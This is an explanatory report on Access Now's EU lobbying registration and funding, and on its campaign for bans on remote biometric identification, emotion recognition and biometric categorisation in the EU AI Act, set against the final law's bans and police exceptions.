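# Access Now's EU lobbying registration and its campaign on surveillance in the AI Act

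## Access Now and the EU lobby register

Access Now is an international non-governmental organisation that works on human rights in digital technology. It runs a digital security helpline, organises the RightsCon conferences, makes grants to smaller groups, intervenes in court cases and lobbies governments. Its Brussels office worked for years on the AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, which the European Commission proposed in April 2021 and the EU adopted in 2024. Access Now wanted the law to ban facial recognition and other biometric surveillance in public places. It campaigned for this alone and in coalitions, first Reclaim Your Face and later #ProtectNotSurveil, which dealt with migration.

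The Transparency Register is the EU's public database of organisations that try to influence its laws and policies. It is usually the first place to look up who a lobbying organisation is, what it spends and whom it meets. It contains less information about NGOs than about companies, and none about what either asked for.

Access Now dates from 2009, according to *Access Now*, its profile in the UIA's yearbook of international organisations. Its audited 2024 accounts (Access Now, 2026) combine the main body, a New York charity, with a second body, Access Now Europe. In *Multi-stakeholder Consultation for Commission Guidelines* (2024), its answer to a Commission questionnaire, the organisation said that its Brussels team covers AI, data protection, freedom of expression and the overlap between digital and migration policy.

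Three people led the work on the AI Act. Fanny Hidvegi, then Policy and Advocacy Director, said in the European AI Fund's *Interview with Fanny Hidvegi, Access Now* that the proposal's risk-based approach fell short of what the organisation had originally hoped for. (The fund, now called the European AI & Society Fund, also donates to Access Now.) Daniel Leufer was a policy analyst in Brussels. Caterina Rodelli submitted the organisation's answers when the Commission asked in 2024 and 2025 how it should interpret the finished law.

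### Who pays for it

Access Now took in $16.2 million in 2024 and spent $15.1 million, according to the US tax filing summarised in Kindora's *Access Now*. Most of its support comes from foundations and development agencies. Access Now's *Funding* page lists the grants by donor, month and amount. The largest donor listed for 2024 is Sida, the Swedish government's aid agency, which gave about $2.8 million in two payments. The Open Society Foundations gave $1.2 million for general costs, and the foreign ministries of Denmark, Finland, Germany and the Netherlands appear repeatedly. Sweden and these four countries all vote on EU laws, so Access Now lobbies some of the states that fund it.

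Access Now received roughly $450,000 in grants marked for Europe in 2024, all from foundations or pooled foundation funds. General support can also pay for its work in Brussels, so the European work probably costs more than that.

Companies supply a smaller share. Those listed for 2024 gave about $1.1 million in total, or about 7 per cent of revenue, including $525,000 from Apple, $175,000 from Microsoft and $50,000 from Meta. Meta's contribution varies widely, and was $650,000 in 2023 and $340,000 in 2025.

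An obvious objection to the corporate money is that Apple, Microsoft and Meta all have a stake in the technology laws that Access Now lobbies on. Access Now comes closest to answering this in its funding policy, under which it refuses any money that compromises its independence, including funding relationships that might influence its policy positions or priorities. In *Our Funding, Transparency, and a Pathway to Sustainability*, it adds that it wants a diverse range of funders and treats transparency as core to its mission.

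Nobody outside Access Now enforces that policy, so the organisation's conduct is better evidence. In December 2024, the same month Microsoft gave it $75,000 in general support, Access Now urged the Commission to presume that all algorithmic and predictive systems fall within the AI Act. That is about the widest scope possible, and a software company would be unlikely to pay an organisation to argue for it. One submission doesn't settle whether donors influence Access Now, since they could also affect which subjects it avoids.

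### How the register works

The register is based on an agreement between the European Parliament, the Commission and the Council of the EU, where the member states' governments sit. The agreement took effect on 1 July 2021. Registration is voluntary, as the EU Transparency Register's *Guidelines* explain, although the agreement's title calls the register mandatory. The three institutions agreed only to make certain kinds of access conditional on registration. Commissioners and their private offices meet only registered lobbyists. An organisation must also register before its staff can hold long-term passes to the Parliament, speak at its committee hearings or take part in its intergroups, which bring together members interested in a subject. For public consultations, the Commission only recommends that respondents quote a register number. An NGO could therefore campaign on the AI Act and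 answer every consultation about it without registering, but it could not meet the commissioner responsible.

Lobbying has a broad meaning in these rules. It takes in meetings, consultation answers, campaigns, position papers and open letters, which covers nearly everything Access Now did on the Act. An applicant works through fifteen headings:

- name, legal form and contact details, with the people legally responsible and in charge of EU relations;
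- goals, the type of interest represented and the EU laws or policies targeted;
- the number of people who do the lobbying;
- memberships and affiliated bodies;
- finances, and a promise to follow the code of conduct.

Some of these details stay private. The Commission's systems then add the registrant's meetings with senior officials, its consultation responses and its seats on expert groups.

Registrants supply the rest themselves and must renew it every twelve months. The register's secretariat screens new applications and can investigate complaints, strike an organisation off and bar it from returning for up to two years. Errors still get through. The *Disclaimer* on LobbyFacts, a website that archives the register's data, warns that some official entries are inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, and that several hundred are duplicates. LobbyFacts is a project of Corporate Europe Observatory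 and LobbyControl, two groups that campaign on corporate lobbying.

NGOs and companies report their finances differently in the register. A company or trade association estimates what it spent on lobbying the EU, including the relevant share of salaries, rent, events, consultants and membership fees, and declares the total as a range. An organisation that represents no commercial interests declares its entire budget, lists its main types of funding, and names any donor who contributed more than €10,000 and more than a tenth of the budget. LobbyFacts says this difference began in September 2021 and has excluded NGOs from its spending rankings for the period since then.

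The two figures measure different things. If an NGO with a worldwide budget of €10 million and a company with a turnover of €10 billion each keep two lobbyists in Brussels, the NGO's entry shows €10 million and the company's perhaps a few hundred thousand. Staff numbers are a fairer basis for comparison because every registrant declares them as full-time equivalents. If a full week is 40 hours, three employees who spend 40, 20 and 10 hours a week on lobbying count as 1.75.

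### Reading an entry

Access Now was in the EU lobby register by July 2016, when it gave its registration number as 71149477682-53 in *ePRIVACY Review* (2016), its response to a consultation on privacy in electronic communications. It is unconfirmed whether that number is still current and what budget, staff, Parliament passes and meetings the entry now lists.

Searching the register by number is safer than searching by name. Access Info Europe and Access Partnership are unrelated organisations, and Access Now has used more than one name, answering a consultation on political advertising in April 2021 as "Access Now Europe". Access Now's *Answer to EU consultation on transparency in sponsored political content* (2021) gives its register number only as "3989", which does not match the register's format. The register lists a consultation answer under an organisation's entry only if the respondent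 gave its number, so this answer is probably not listed under Access Now's entry.

The budget on the entry may be that of the worldwide organisation, because an organisation with branches in several countries is supposed to register once for all of them. In that case, on the 2024 figures, the ten-per-cent rule would require Access Now to name Sida, and perhaps the Danish foreign ministry, but no technology company, because Apple's $525,000 is far below the threshold of about $1.6 million. Access Now's own website is therefore a better source than the register for finding out which technology companies fund it.

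The EU register no longer collects NGOs' lobbying costs, but older entries include them. European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of privacy and civil-rights groups that coordinated Reclaim Your Face, first registered on 28 January 2011. For the financial year 2020, before the rules changed, LobbyFacts' *European Digital Rights (EDRi)* gives an estimate of €300,000 to €399,999 for lobbying alone, not the total budget. It also lists six lobbyists, equal to 5.5 full-time posts, three of them with Parliament passes. The costs come to between €55,000 and €73,000 per full-time post, about what a salary and a desk in Brussels might cost, so EDRi's lobbying was probably almost all staff time.

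The same record lists 22 meetings with the Commission but doesn't give the period they cover. For most of the register's history, such counts covered only meetings with commissioners, their private offices and directors-general. LobbyFacts estimates that these were about 400 people in an institution of more than 30,000. *New data, more corporate access* (Raphaël Kergueno, 2025), an article for the Brussels office of the anti-corruption group Transparency International, reports that the Commission extended the duty to report meetings to all its managers in December 2024. The AI Act had already been law for months by then, so the data doesn't include lobbyists' meetings with the middle managers who worked on the draft.

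Meetings still give the best available picture of the balance between NGOs and business. Transparency International EU's *Who really has the EU's ear* (2026) reports that 16 per cent of Commission meetings involved NGOs, and that 84 of the 100 organisations with the most access were corporate interests. Those figures cover all policy fields, so the balance on technology could differ. The Parliament's logs are harder to use. Its members recorded 63,518 meetings in less than two years from June 2024, but Transparency International EU found that only slightly over half of members log meetings in a way that lets readers match them to the register.

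### The law that Access Now was lobbying on

A register entry lists the laws an organisation tries to influence but not the changes it wanted. Readers have to compare its submissions with the successive drafts to find those.

An EU regulation starts as a proposal from the Commission. The directly elected Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, then each work out their own version. In the Parliament, committees draft amendments and the full chamber votes. In the Council, diplomats and ministers negotiate a common text. Negotiators from both institutions then meet the Commission in closed sessions called trilogues to settle the final wording, which both institutions must approve. Outsiders have the best chance of influencing the text early, because once trilogues begin they depend on leaked texts and on negotiators who will listen to them. Access Now filed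 its *Submission to the European Commission's Consultation on the Artificial Intelligence Act* in August 2021, four months after the proposal, and called the draft a workable framework that needed significant changes.

The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024. It sorts uses of AI by risk, and Article 5 lists the uses it prohibits. Three of these bans concern manipulation, the exploitation of vulnerable people and social scoring. The other five bear directly on surveillance:

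- predicting whether an individual will commit a crime;
- building face-recognition databases by untargeted scraping of the internet or of CCTV footage;
- emotion recognition, which means inferring people's emotions or intentions from bodily data, at work and in education;
- biometric categorisation, which means sorting people into groups from bodily data, where the aim is to infer certain sensitive traits;
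- real-time remote biometric identification by law enforcement in publicly accessible spaces.

All of these except the ban on scraping carry exceptions. The bans have applied since 2 February 2025.

The AI Act permits high-risk systems but places duties on their providers and deployers. Some of these systems are safety components of products that other EU laws already regulate. The rest fall under eight areas listed in an annex, including biometrics, law enforcement, and migration and border control. The provider, which develops the system or puts it on the market, must meet standards for data quality, documentation, accuracy and human oversight, and the system must pass a conformity assessment before it is sold or used. The deployer, which uses the system, must do so correctly and monitor it. A provider can argue that a system in one of the eight areas is not high-risk, for instance because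 it performs only a narrow procedural task, but not if the system profiles people. Much of the dispute over surveillance was about whether to ban a given use under Article 5 or permit it as high-risk.

Remote biometric identification (RBI) was the most contested case. Access Now's *Targeted stakeholder consultation on classification of AI systems as high-risk* (2025), which contains Rodelli's answers to a Commission questionnaire, includes the Commission's explanation of the term. An RBI system recognises people at a distance, without their active participation, by comparing bodily data such as the shape of a face with a database. Unlocking a phone with one's face doesn't count, because the phone only checks whether the user is its owner.

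Real-time RBI identifies people as they pass the camera, and post RBI identifies them later from recordings. The Act bans police from using real-time RBI in public spaces, with exceptions, and treats post RBI as high-risk. In the same answer, Access Now gave the example of police scanning a public place for someone they believe is about to detonate a bomb, which is real-time use under one of the exceptions. Its example of post RBI was police taking a still image of a suspect from CCTV footage of a serious crime and running it through a database. The matching software could be identical in both cases. Access Now warned that some governments might exploit this to get around the ban, by running a system in near-real time while giving it features more typical of post RBI.

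## The campaign for a ban on biometric mass surveillance, 2020 to 2022

Before there was a draft of the AI Act, Fanny Hidvegi of Access Now sat on the High-Level Expert Group on AI, which advised the Commission on its AI strategy. When the group issued its policy recommendations in June 2019, Access Now complained in *European Union* that they did too little to enforce human rights standards.

The Commission published its White Paper on AI, the consultation document that preceded the law, on 19 February 2020. It planned to treat remote biometric identification as high-risk and require checks rather than ban it. Access Now responded in June with its *Submission to the Consultation on the White Paper on Artificial Intelligence* (2020). It objected that the Commission wanted trustworthy AI mainly because distrust was slowing adoption, and it listed eight kinds of AI to ban, including indiscriminate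 biometric surveillance in public spaces, predictive policing, general scoring of citizens, and software that claims to read emotions or sexual orientation from faces.

Access Now argued that mass surveillance should be illegal however cheap or accurate it became, so software that misidentified fewer faces would not answer its objection. In 2020, it still accepted that national laws could allow police to make targeted identity checks that were proportionate to the situation. It had also joined a network of 44 organisations that wanted the EU to ban biometric mass surveillance.

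### Reclaim Your Face

EDRi coordinated the public campaign for the ban, Reclaim Your Face. Access Now was one of 22 organisations that led it, and 76 had joined by the summer of 2022. EDRi gave all but €2,000 of the €46,786 in funding that the organisers declared for the campaign's petition. Access Now isn't among the declared funders.

The petition was a European Citizens' Initiative, the EU's official procedure for citizens who want a new law. The organisers have a year to collect a million signatures, including a minimum number in each of at least seven countries (European Citizens' Initiative Forum, 2025). Each country's minimum depends on how many seats it has in the European Parliament. The Commission must then meet the organisers and publish a formal reply, according to Reclaim Your Face's *Why a European Citizens' Initiative?*. It doesn't have to propose a law.

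The European Commission (2021) registered the initiative on 7 January 2021. Signing opened on 17 February, when Reuters reported that the organisers hoped to pressure the EU ahead of its AI legislation. The Commission later extended the deadline to 1 August 2022 because of the pandemic.

More than 43,500 people had signed by the end of March 2021. Reclaim Your Face put the count at 71,000 in May 2022, and its *Goodbye ECI, hello AI Act negotiations!* (2022) gives a final figure of almost 80,000, about 8 per cent of the target. Over half of those signatures came in the first six weeks, at roughly 1,000 a day, and the rate then fell to about 75 a day.

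The organisers attributed the shortfall to their refusal, on privacy grounds, to use targeted advertising on social media. They said all six initiatives that had reached a million signatures by then had used it. The form probably put people off too, because signatories had to give a name and nationality, plus either an address and date of birth or an identity number, so that national authorities could verify the signatures. People who worry about surveillance may be the least willing to give these details online. The initiative is not among the fourteen that had succeeded by February 2026, according to the European Citizens' Initiative Forum (2026).

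On 1 April 2021, 52 organisations, including Access Now, cited the signatures in a letter to Didier Reynders, the commissioner for justice, which Statewatch published as *Seeking your support for a specific ban on biometric mass surveillance practices* (2021). Europe's data protection law already restricted the use of biometric data, but the organisations argued that a new ban was needed because companies and public bodies got round the general rule by claiming that people had consented, and police forces relied on a clause permitting use where "strictly necessary". In Italy, campaigners had got a facial recognition system in Como shut down, but Turin then introduced one.

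The campaign's national successes supported arguments both for and against a new ban. Italy's data protection authority rejected a real-time system that the police had acquired. In March 2022 it also fined Clearview AI, a company that searches for faces in images taken from the internet, €20 million. Both decisions relied on existing law, so a government could cite them as evidence that this law worked. Campaigners answered that they had to fight each system separately, usually once it was already running.

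### What the Commission's draft banned

The Commission published its draft on 21 April 2021, the date given in the Library of Congress' *European Union* (2021). (Access Now's own timeline of the Act has 12 April, presumably a slip.) The draft banned police from using real-time RBI in publicly accessible spaces unless this was strictly necessary for one of three purposes:

- searching for specific potential victims of crime, including missing children;
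- preventing a specific, substantial and imminent threat to people's lives or physical safety, or a terrorist attack;
- finding, identifying or prosecuting someone suspected of one of the 32 types of offence in the EU's arrest warrant rules, if the maximum sentence was at least three years.

A court or an independent authority had to approve each use in advance, except in an emergency, when police could start first and request approval during or afterwards. Each use also needed limits on its duration, its location and the people it covered. Each of the three exceptions applied only in member states that passed a law allowing it.

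Much of what the campaign objected to fell outside the ban. Companies could use RBI, and so could public authorities for purposes other than policing. Police could use post RBI. The draft classed both real-time and post RBI as high-risk, and data protection law still applied. For most emotion recognition and biometric categorisation, the only new duty was to tell people about the system, with an exception for law enforcement. Lie detectors and emotion detectors for police and border authorities counted as high-risk.

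Access Now credited pressure from civil society groups and 116 members of the European Parliament for the draft containing any bans. That is plausible for the ban on remote biometric identification, since the White Paper had proposed only to regulate the technology.

### Access Now's rewrite

In August 2021, Access Now proposed its own changes to the draft. Its *Submission to the European Commission's adoption consultation on the Artificial Intelligence Act* started with definitions, because a ban on emotion recognition would cover only the systems that met the Act's definition. The draft's definition included only systems that use biometric data, which had to relate to a person's body or behaviour and also allow or confirm that person's unique identification. A template of someone's face meets both conditions. Heart rate, gait and the skin's electrical response relate to the body but may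 not uniquely identify anyone, so systems that use them might fall outside the definition.

Access Now proposed broadening the draft AI Act's definition of an emotion recognition system, which covered only systems that used biometric data. It wanted to replace "biometric data" with data on people's physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics, and to add groups to the definition so that software reading the mood of a crowd would count. Under the draft's definition, the vendor of a wristband that infers employees' stress from their pulse could argue that the readings aren't biometric data because they may not identify anyone. If that were so, the wristband wouldn't be an emotion recognition system, and the employer would have no duty under the draft to tell staff what it does. A ban on emotion recognition that kept the same definition would miss the wristband too.

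Access Now wanted a narrower definition of biometric categorisation. The draft's examples ranged from hair colour and tattoos to ethnic origin and sexual or political orientation. Software can tell hair colour from a photograph, but Access Now denied that it could tell political orientation. The organisation wanted the definition to cover only categories that one can reasonably infer from the data, and wanted to ban categorisation by any others.

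Access Now assumed that the Commission had taken these examples from Michal Kosinski, a business school professor who had published papers on detecting sexual and political orientation from facial images. It cited several scholars' criticisms of his work and linked it to phrenology, the discredited practice of judging character from the shape of the skull. It argued that such inferences violate human dignity whether or not the research is sound, because they treat opinions, which people can change, as fixed by biology.

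This argument is weaker than it looks. Software that guesses people's politics from photographs somewhat better than chance relies on a correlation, perhaps with age, grooming or expression, which doesn't imply that a face determines a vote. A better reason for a ban is that police or employers might act on the guess, whether or not it is right. Access Now made that case well about emotion recognition. Security forces could detain protesters because software has labelled them aggressive, even if the label is meaningless.

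Access Now also had better evidence on emotion recognition. A review by the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett and colleagues had found that the science did not support reading emotions from facial expressions. A study by Lauren Rhue had found that emotion recognition systems attribute more negative emotions to Black people. Access Now wanted a complete ban, even in health care, with exceptions only if someone later proved that a system worked and did not undermine rights. This went further than the European Data Protection Supervisor and the European Data Protection Board, which would have exempted some health and research uses.

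On RBI, Access Now followed those two bodies. Its text would have banned any automated recognition of human features in publicly accessible spaces, by anyone and for any purpose, whether the system used faces, gait, fingerprints, DNA, voices or keystrokes. It dropped the draft's distinction between real-time and post RBI, its restriction to police, and all three exceptions. The Commission's ban would not have covered Clearview AI, for example, because the company offered only post RBI. Read literally, though, Access Now's wording might also have banned automatic passport gates, since airports are publicly accessible.

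The submission also proposed banning predictive policing and various uses of AI in migration control. It would have widened the draft's bans on manipulation and social scoring, for instance by applying the scoring ban to companies as well as public authorities.

The draft allowed the Commission to add uses to the high-risk list but had no procedure for adding to the banned ones. Access Now wanted one, with six criteria for a ban:

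- the system's purpose conflicts directly with fundamental rights, democracy or the rule of law;
- it poses an unacceptable risk to them;
- neither technical fixes nor legal safeguards can reduce the risk enough;
- the risk is likely to fall disproportionately on marginalised groups;
- the possible harm is so severe that even a low probability is intolerable;
- the system infringes an absolute right, meaning one that permits no exceptions.

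Meeting any one of these criteria would have been enough for a ban, so they could have applied very widely. The Commission had warned that credit scoring could perpetuate discrimination by ethnic origin, disability or age, yet classed it as high-risk. The criterion on marginalised groups could have moved credit scoring and much of the rest of the high-risk list into Article 5. Access Now said that clear criteria would give developers legal certainty, but it left open who should apply them, suggesting either an independent European AI board or the Commission, which would be bound by regulators' opinions.

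### The coalition's amendments

Access Now and nine other groups drafted a joint statement in November 2021. Statewatch's *EU*, a news item that reprints the statement, gives both 114 and 115 as the number of signatories, and the coalition was counting 123 by May 2022. The statement's demands on biometrics were close to those in Access Now's submission. The groups also asked for a ban on selling remote biometric identification systems that buyers would foreseeably use in prohibited ways, and for a requirement that deployers assess the effect on fundamental rights before using any high-risk system.

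In October 2021 the Parliament passed a non-binding resolution against police processing of biometric data that leads to mass surveillance in public spaces. But when its two lead committees published their draft report on the AI Act in April 2022, they left the provisions on remote biometric identification (RBI) unchanged. In *EU Parliament's Draft Of AI Act*, Access Now welcomed a new ban on predicting individuals' crimes and regretted the lack of one on emotion recognition. Caterina Rodelli said the exceptions for RBI were so broad that the Act was "practically providing a legal basis for this dystopian technology". A joint response on the website of AlgorithmWatch, another member of the coalition, also called the lack of changes on RBI disappointing.

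In May 2022 the coalition published its proposals as detailed amendments. Access Now's timeline lists fourteen papers. It took the lead alone on one, which would have allowed the EU to update every risk category, including the bans. It shared the lead on four others:

- a ban on emotion recognition, with EDRi and the European Disability Forum;
- a ban on biometric categorisation in public spaces, and on discriminatory categorisation anywhere, with EDRi;
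- a ban on all RBI in publicly accessible spaces, with EDRi;
- stricter safeguards for the biometric systems that would remain legal, with EDRi.

Access Now also helped to draft the paper on migration. Other groups led on predictive policing, transparency and people's right to complain. According to EDRi's *The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act*, the emotion recognition paper had a limited exemption for technology that assists people with disabilities, an exemption missing from Access Now's own 2021 text.

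EDRi's paper on remote biometric identification (RBI), *Joint civil society recommendations for an EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2022), covered more than cameras. It also proposed restrictions on the databases against which RBI systems compare faces, and on services like Clearview AI's. The paper disputed the idea that delay makes "post" RBI, which identifies people from recordings, safer, and argued that the extra time makes the intrusion worse. With a month of recordings, for example, police could trace where one person had been and whom they had met.

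On 10 May, Access Now and 52 other organisations made the same case to MEPs in an open letter published by one of the signatories, the free-expression group ARTICLE 19 (2022). They asked MEPs to extend the ban to both public and private actors, include post RBI and delete the exceptions. They said passport gates would stay legal because the ban would cover only systems with cameras far enough away to scan several people.

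Campaigners from four countries met Dragoş Tudorache and Brando Benifei, the two MEPs leading on the Act. Tudorache then promised to table amendments for a wider ban, and Reclaim Your Face said that a clear majority of the Parliament seemed to support its position. But when the amendments were tabled in June 2022, Reclaim Your Face's *Parliament calls loud and clear for a ban on biometric mass surveillance* counted 177 MEPs, about a quarter of the chamber, in support of a stronger ban. Only 24 had tabled the complete ban that Access Now wanted. Neither figure predicts a vote, because many MEPs who would vote for an amendment never sign one.

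### The case for police exceptions

The Commission agreed with the campaigners about much of the harm. In the recitals of its draft, which follow the *Explanatory Memorandum*, it said that real-time remote biometric identification could affect the private lives of a large part of the population, make people feel constantly watched and deter them from protesting. It argued for exceptions because a few public interests outweigh these harms. If a child is missing or an attack is imminent, finding a match in recordings the next day may be too late. Judges would check that each use was necessary, the watchlist would have to suit the case, and any member state could refuse to allow such uses at all.

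The Commission treated real-time RBI more strictly than post RBI because live matches have an immediate effect and leave little opportunity for checks or corrections. Someone comparing a suspect with old footage has time to notice a mistake that an officer who stops a passer-by after an alert may miss.

At least some governments were content with the exceptions or wanted more freedom. Italy's comments in the Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021) proposed no change to the exceptions, although the 53 organisations credited Italy with Europe's first moratorium on public facial recognition. Statewatch reported in November 2021 that interior ministries wanted private companies to be able to run RBI systems on behalf of the police. Germany's new coalition government, by contrast, called for an EU-wide ban. The industry body Eurosmart preferred oversight to a ban, and warned in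 its *Position paper on proposed amendments on Artificial Intelligence Act* (2022) that some of the MEPs' amendments would end real-time police use entirely.

The campaigners replied that RBI cannot be targeted in the way the exceptions assumed, because a camera has to scan everyone who passes to find one person. Access Now also quoted the data protection bodies' warning that there will almost always be enough suspects at large to justify running the system continuously. This warning is a serious objection to the third exception, because it covers 32 types of offence, but a much weaker objection to a search for one missing child.

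Rodelli's claim that the Act would provide a legal basis for remote biometric identification is harder to defend. The draft stated that it was not meant to provide the legal basis for processing personal data. Police could already use biometric data where national law allowed it and the use was strictly necessary, and the draft's closed list of purposes was tighter than that rule. The campaigners had a stronger argument that the list would show governments which uses the EU found acceptable, and so encourage them to pass the national laws that the exceptions required.

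The campaign's most general argument concerned equipment, since police can use RBI in an emergency only if the cameras, the software and a database of faces are ready beforehand. Access Now argued that people who know a system is in place and may be switched on can no longer expect to be anonymous in public and will hesitate to join a protest. It is hard to measure how many would stay away, and the argument applies less to police who bring cameras to one station for an afternoon and then remove them. But the draft's limits on time and place covered only the use of real-time RBI, so a city could have installed a system in every square and waited for a reason to turn it on.

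## The bans on biometric surveillance in the final Act, and their exceptions

Few MEPs had sponsored the complete ban on remote biometric identification (RBI) that Access Now wanted, but on 11 May 2023 the Parliament's two lead committees adopted something close to it. Their text banned police, other authorities and companies from using real-time RBI in publicly accessible spaces, without exceptions. It allowed post RBI only where police had a court's permission to look for someone in connection with a serious crime already committed. It also banned predictive policing, discriminatory biometric categorisation, the mass scraping of biometric data to build surveillance databases, and emotion recognition in policing, border management, workplaces and education.

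In *Big wins, but gaps remain*, Access Now called the vote a victory for fundamental rights because the text contained protections that it and its coalition partners had advocated. The Commission's draft had included only one of these bans, on real-time RBI, and had exempted much police work from it. The committees still offered less than Access Now had sought in August 2021, when it wanted to end all RBI in public spaces and emotion recognition everywhere. Access Now's remaining complaints were mostly about migration and a new clause that let providers decide for themselves whether their systems were high-risk.

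The full Parliament confirmed the text on 14 June by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions, after rejecting an attempt by the centre-right EPP group to restore exceptions for police. Daniel Leufer said in Access Now's *Historic vote in the European Parliament* (2023) that the Parliament's negotiators now had a strong mandate for the trilogues. They needed it because most governments wanted the police exceptions back.

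### The December 2023 deal

The Council had settled its position in December 2022. It kept the Commission's three exceptions for real-time remote biometric identification and widened two of them, so that police could also use it to protect critical infrastructure and to look for suspects in some offences outside the EU's arrest warrant rules. It excluded national security, defence and military uses from the law.

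Governments had a legal reason for excluding national security, because the EU treaties make it the sole responsibility of each member state. On policing, they had a practical reason. When the Council announced the final deal, it cited the need to preserve law enforcement's ability to use AI. That argument is strongest in the urgent cases the Commission cited in 2021, such as a missing child, because a ban without exceptions would block a biometric search even if a judge approved it.

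Austria stated before the Act's final adoption that the exceptions "are too far-reaching", according to EDRi's *How to fight Biometric Mass Surveillance after the AI Act* (2024).

Negotiators reached a deal on 8 December 2023, after three days of talks. The Parliament accepted the police exceptions and the national security exclusion, and gave up its ban on emotion recognition by police and border authorities. In return, it got a shorter list of offences for which police could use real-time remote biometric identification (RBI). The deal also kept four surveillance bans that were not in the Commission's draft, though most were weaker than in the Parliament's text.

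### Real-time identification by police

Article 5 bans law enforcement from using real-time RBI in publicly accessible spaces unless this is strictly necessary for one of three purposes:

- a targeted search for specific victims of abduction, human trafficking or sexual exploitation, or a search for missing people;
- preventing a specific, substantial and imminent threat to people's lives or physical safety, or a genuine threat of a terrorist attack that is either present or foreseeable;
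- locating or identifying someone suspected of one of 16 types of offence, such as murder, rape, drug trafficking or sabotage, if the maximum sentence is at least four years.

The exception for suspects is considerably narrower than in the Commission's proposal, which covered 32 types of offence and set a threshold of three years. The exception for terrorism is broader than it looks, because a "foreseeable" attack need not be imminent. EDRi argues that this word permits speculative use and wants national laws to omit it.

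Before police can rely on the exceptions in Article 5, their country must pass a law that permits the use. That law may be stricter than the Act but not looser. Police must then assess the effect on fundamental rights, register the system in an EU database and obtain authorisation from a court or an independent administrative authority. Each use must be limited in time, place and the people sought, and police may use the system only to confirm the identity of the person they are targeting. They must report each use to two national regulators, and they cannot make a decision with adverse legal effects on someone based solely on a match by the software.

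In an urgent case, police may start before they have authorisation, but they must request it within 24 hours. If the authority refuses, they must stop at once and delete the data and results. The Commission's draft set no deadline for the request.

### The other surveillance bans

The ban on untargeted scraping of faces has no written exception, but the word "untargeted" limits it. Searching the internet for pictures of a particular person, for example, falls outside the ban.

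The Act bans AI systems that infer people's emotions at work and in education, except for medical or safety reasons. Its recitals cite the imbalance of power between employer and employee or school and pupil as the reason for choosing these two settings, and they acknowledge serious doubts about the science. Both points apply at least as well to a police interview, but the Act permits emotion recognition there as a high-risk use and doesn't require police to tell people about the system.

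Access Now had more success with the definition of "biometric data", which determines which systems these rules cover. In 2021 it objected that the draft definition included only data that could uniquely identify someone. The final definition drops that requirement and covers data from the technical processing of a person's physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics. A wristband that infers stress from an employee's pulse should therefore count as an emotion recognition system. Some doubt remains because a recital says the term should be interpreted in the light of data protection law, which still has the requirement.

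The ban on biometric categorisation covers systems that use individuals' biometric data to infer their race, political opinions, trade union membership, religious or philosophical beliefs, sex life or sexual orientation. This includes inferring political opinions from faces, an idea Access Now had compared to phrenology. EDRi points out that the list omits gender, gender identity, health and disability. The ban exempts the labelling or filtering of lawfully acquired biometric datasets, such as police sorting photographs by hair colour.

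The Act bans systems that rely solely on profiling or personality traits to assess a person's risk of offending. Police may still use software to support a human assessment that already rests on verifiable facts linked to a crime. The ban covers only predictions about people, so it doesn't apply to software that predicts where burglaries will happen. A vendor can also easily argue that its product is not banned because it doesn't rely solely on profiling or personality traits.

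### Recordings and national security

The Act permits post RBI as a high-risk use, largely because police have time to check a match, which is the reason the Commission gave in 2021. Comparing a suspect's picture with a database is also closer to ordinary investigative work than scanning a crowd is.

Post RBI carries more duties than other high-risk uses. Police who search recordings for a suspect or convicted person must obtain authorisation beforehand or request it within 48 hours. They don't need it for the initial identification of a potential suspect based on objective facts linked to the offence, so a detective could run a still image of a robber through a database without authorisation. The Act forbids untargeted searches that have no link to a crime, a threat of one or a missing person, such as tracing everyone who attended a peaceful march. Police could still trace one suspect through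 a month of footage, which the campaigners considered more intrusive than a live match.

The national security exemption is a much larger gap, because none of these safeguards applies under it. The Act excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether by a public body or a company. An intelligence service could scan a square for foreign agents without complying with Article 5. If police used the same cameras to find a robber, the Act would apply to that use.

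EDRi argues that the treaties don't allow such a blanket exclusion. A 2020 ruling by the EU's Court of Justice on telephone and internet data lends this some support. The court held that governments cannot escape EU law merely by invoking national security. But that case was about existing EU obligations, so it doesn't settle whether EU lawmakers may leave national security out of a new law.

| Subject | What Access Now wanted | What the 2024 Act does |
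|---|---|---|
| Real-time RBI in public | A ban for everyone, without exceptions | Bans police use, with three exceptions |
| Post RBI in public | A ban | Permits it as high-risk |
| Scraping of faces | A ban on mass scraping | Bans untargeted scraping |
| Emotion recognition | A ban in all settings | Bans it at work and in education, except for medical or safety reasons |
| Biometric categorisation | A ban in public spaces, and on discriminatory uses anywhere | Bans inferring certain sensitive traits, with an exemption for labelling and filtering data |
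| Crime prediction | A ban on predictive policing | Bans predictions about individuals based solely on profiling or personality |
| Definition of biometric data | No unique-identification test | Drops the test |
| National security | No exclusion | Excludes it |

### Failure or restriction?

When the Parliament approved the final text on 13 March 2024, Access Now called it "a failure for human rights, a victory for industry and law enforcement". Leufer said the prohibitions were so full of loopholes that they didn't ban some of the most dangerous uses (Access Now, *The EU AI Act*, 2024). Access Now blamed lobbying by industry and law enforcement agencies, and objected that police could keep their use of high-risk systems out of the public database. AlgorithmWatch was nearly as harsh. Its *EU's AI Act fails to set gold standard for human rights* (Aszódi, 2024) urged lawmakers elsewhere to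 learn from the EU's mistakes.

That verdict is fair when the Act is compared with the Parliament's text, but the Act is still more restrictive than the law that applied before it. Police who use live facial recognition can no longer rely on the general "strictly necessary" clause of data protection law. They may use it only if their country has passed a specific law allowing it, and only for the purposes listed in the Act.

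EDRi shared Access Now's disappointment but called the default ban on police use a win. Its guide advises campaigners to block national authorising laws or persuade governments to pass complete bans, with Germany and Austria the most likely to do so. If a law is coming anyway, campaigners can press for fewer exceptions, a six-year sentence threshold, a judge's approval in every case and no urgent procedure. After that, they can complain to the authorities that enforce the Act, to data protection regulators or to the courts.

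Some of the guide's legal readings are optimistic. EDRi follows the law professor Douwe Korff in arguing that police can only "confirm" an identity they already know, which would rule out searching for unknown suspects. This reading fits one clause of Article 5, but the exception for suspects expressly allows police to identify them.

The guide also treats RBI by companies and non-police authorities as already illegal, citing a recital about data protection authorities' decisions to prohibit such uses. A recital can guide interpretation, but it doesn't create a ban, so opponents of a supermarket's plan to scan its customers would have to rely on data protection law. Regulators' past decisions suggest that law may be enough in practice, but it isn't the explicit ban on private use that Access Now had asked for.

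### The Commission's guidelines

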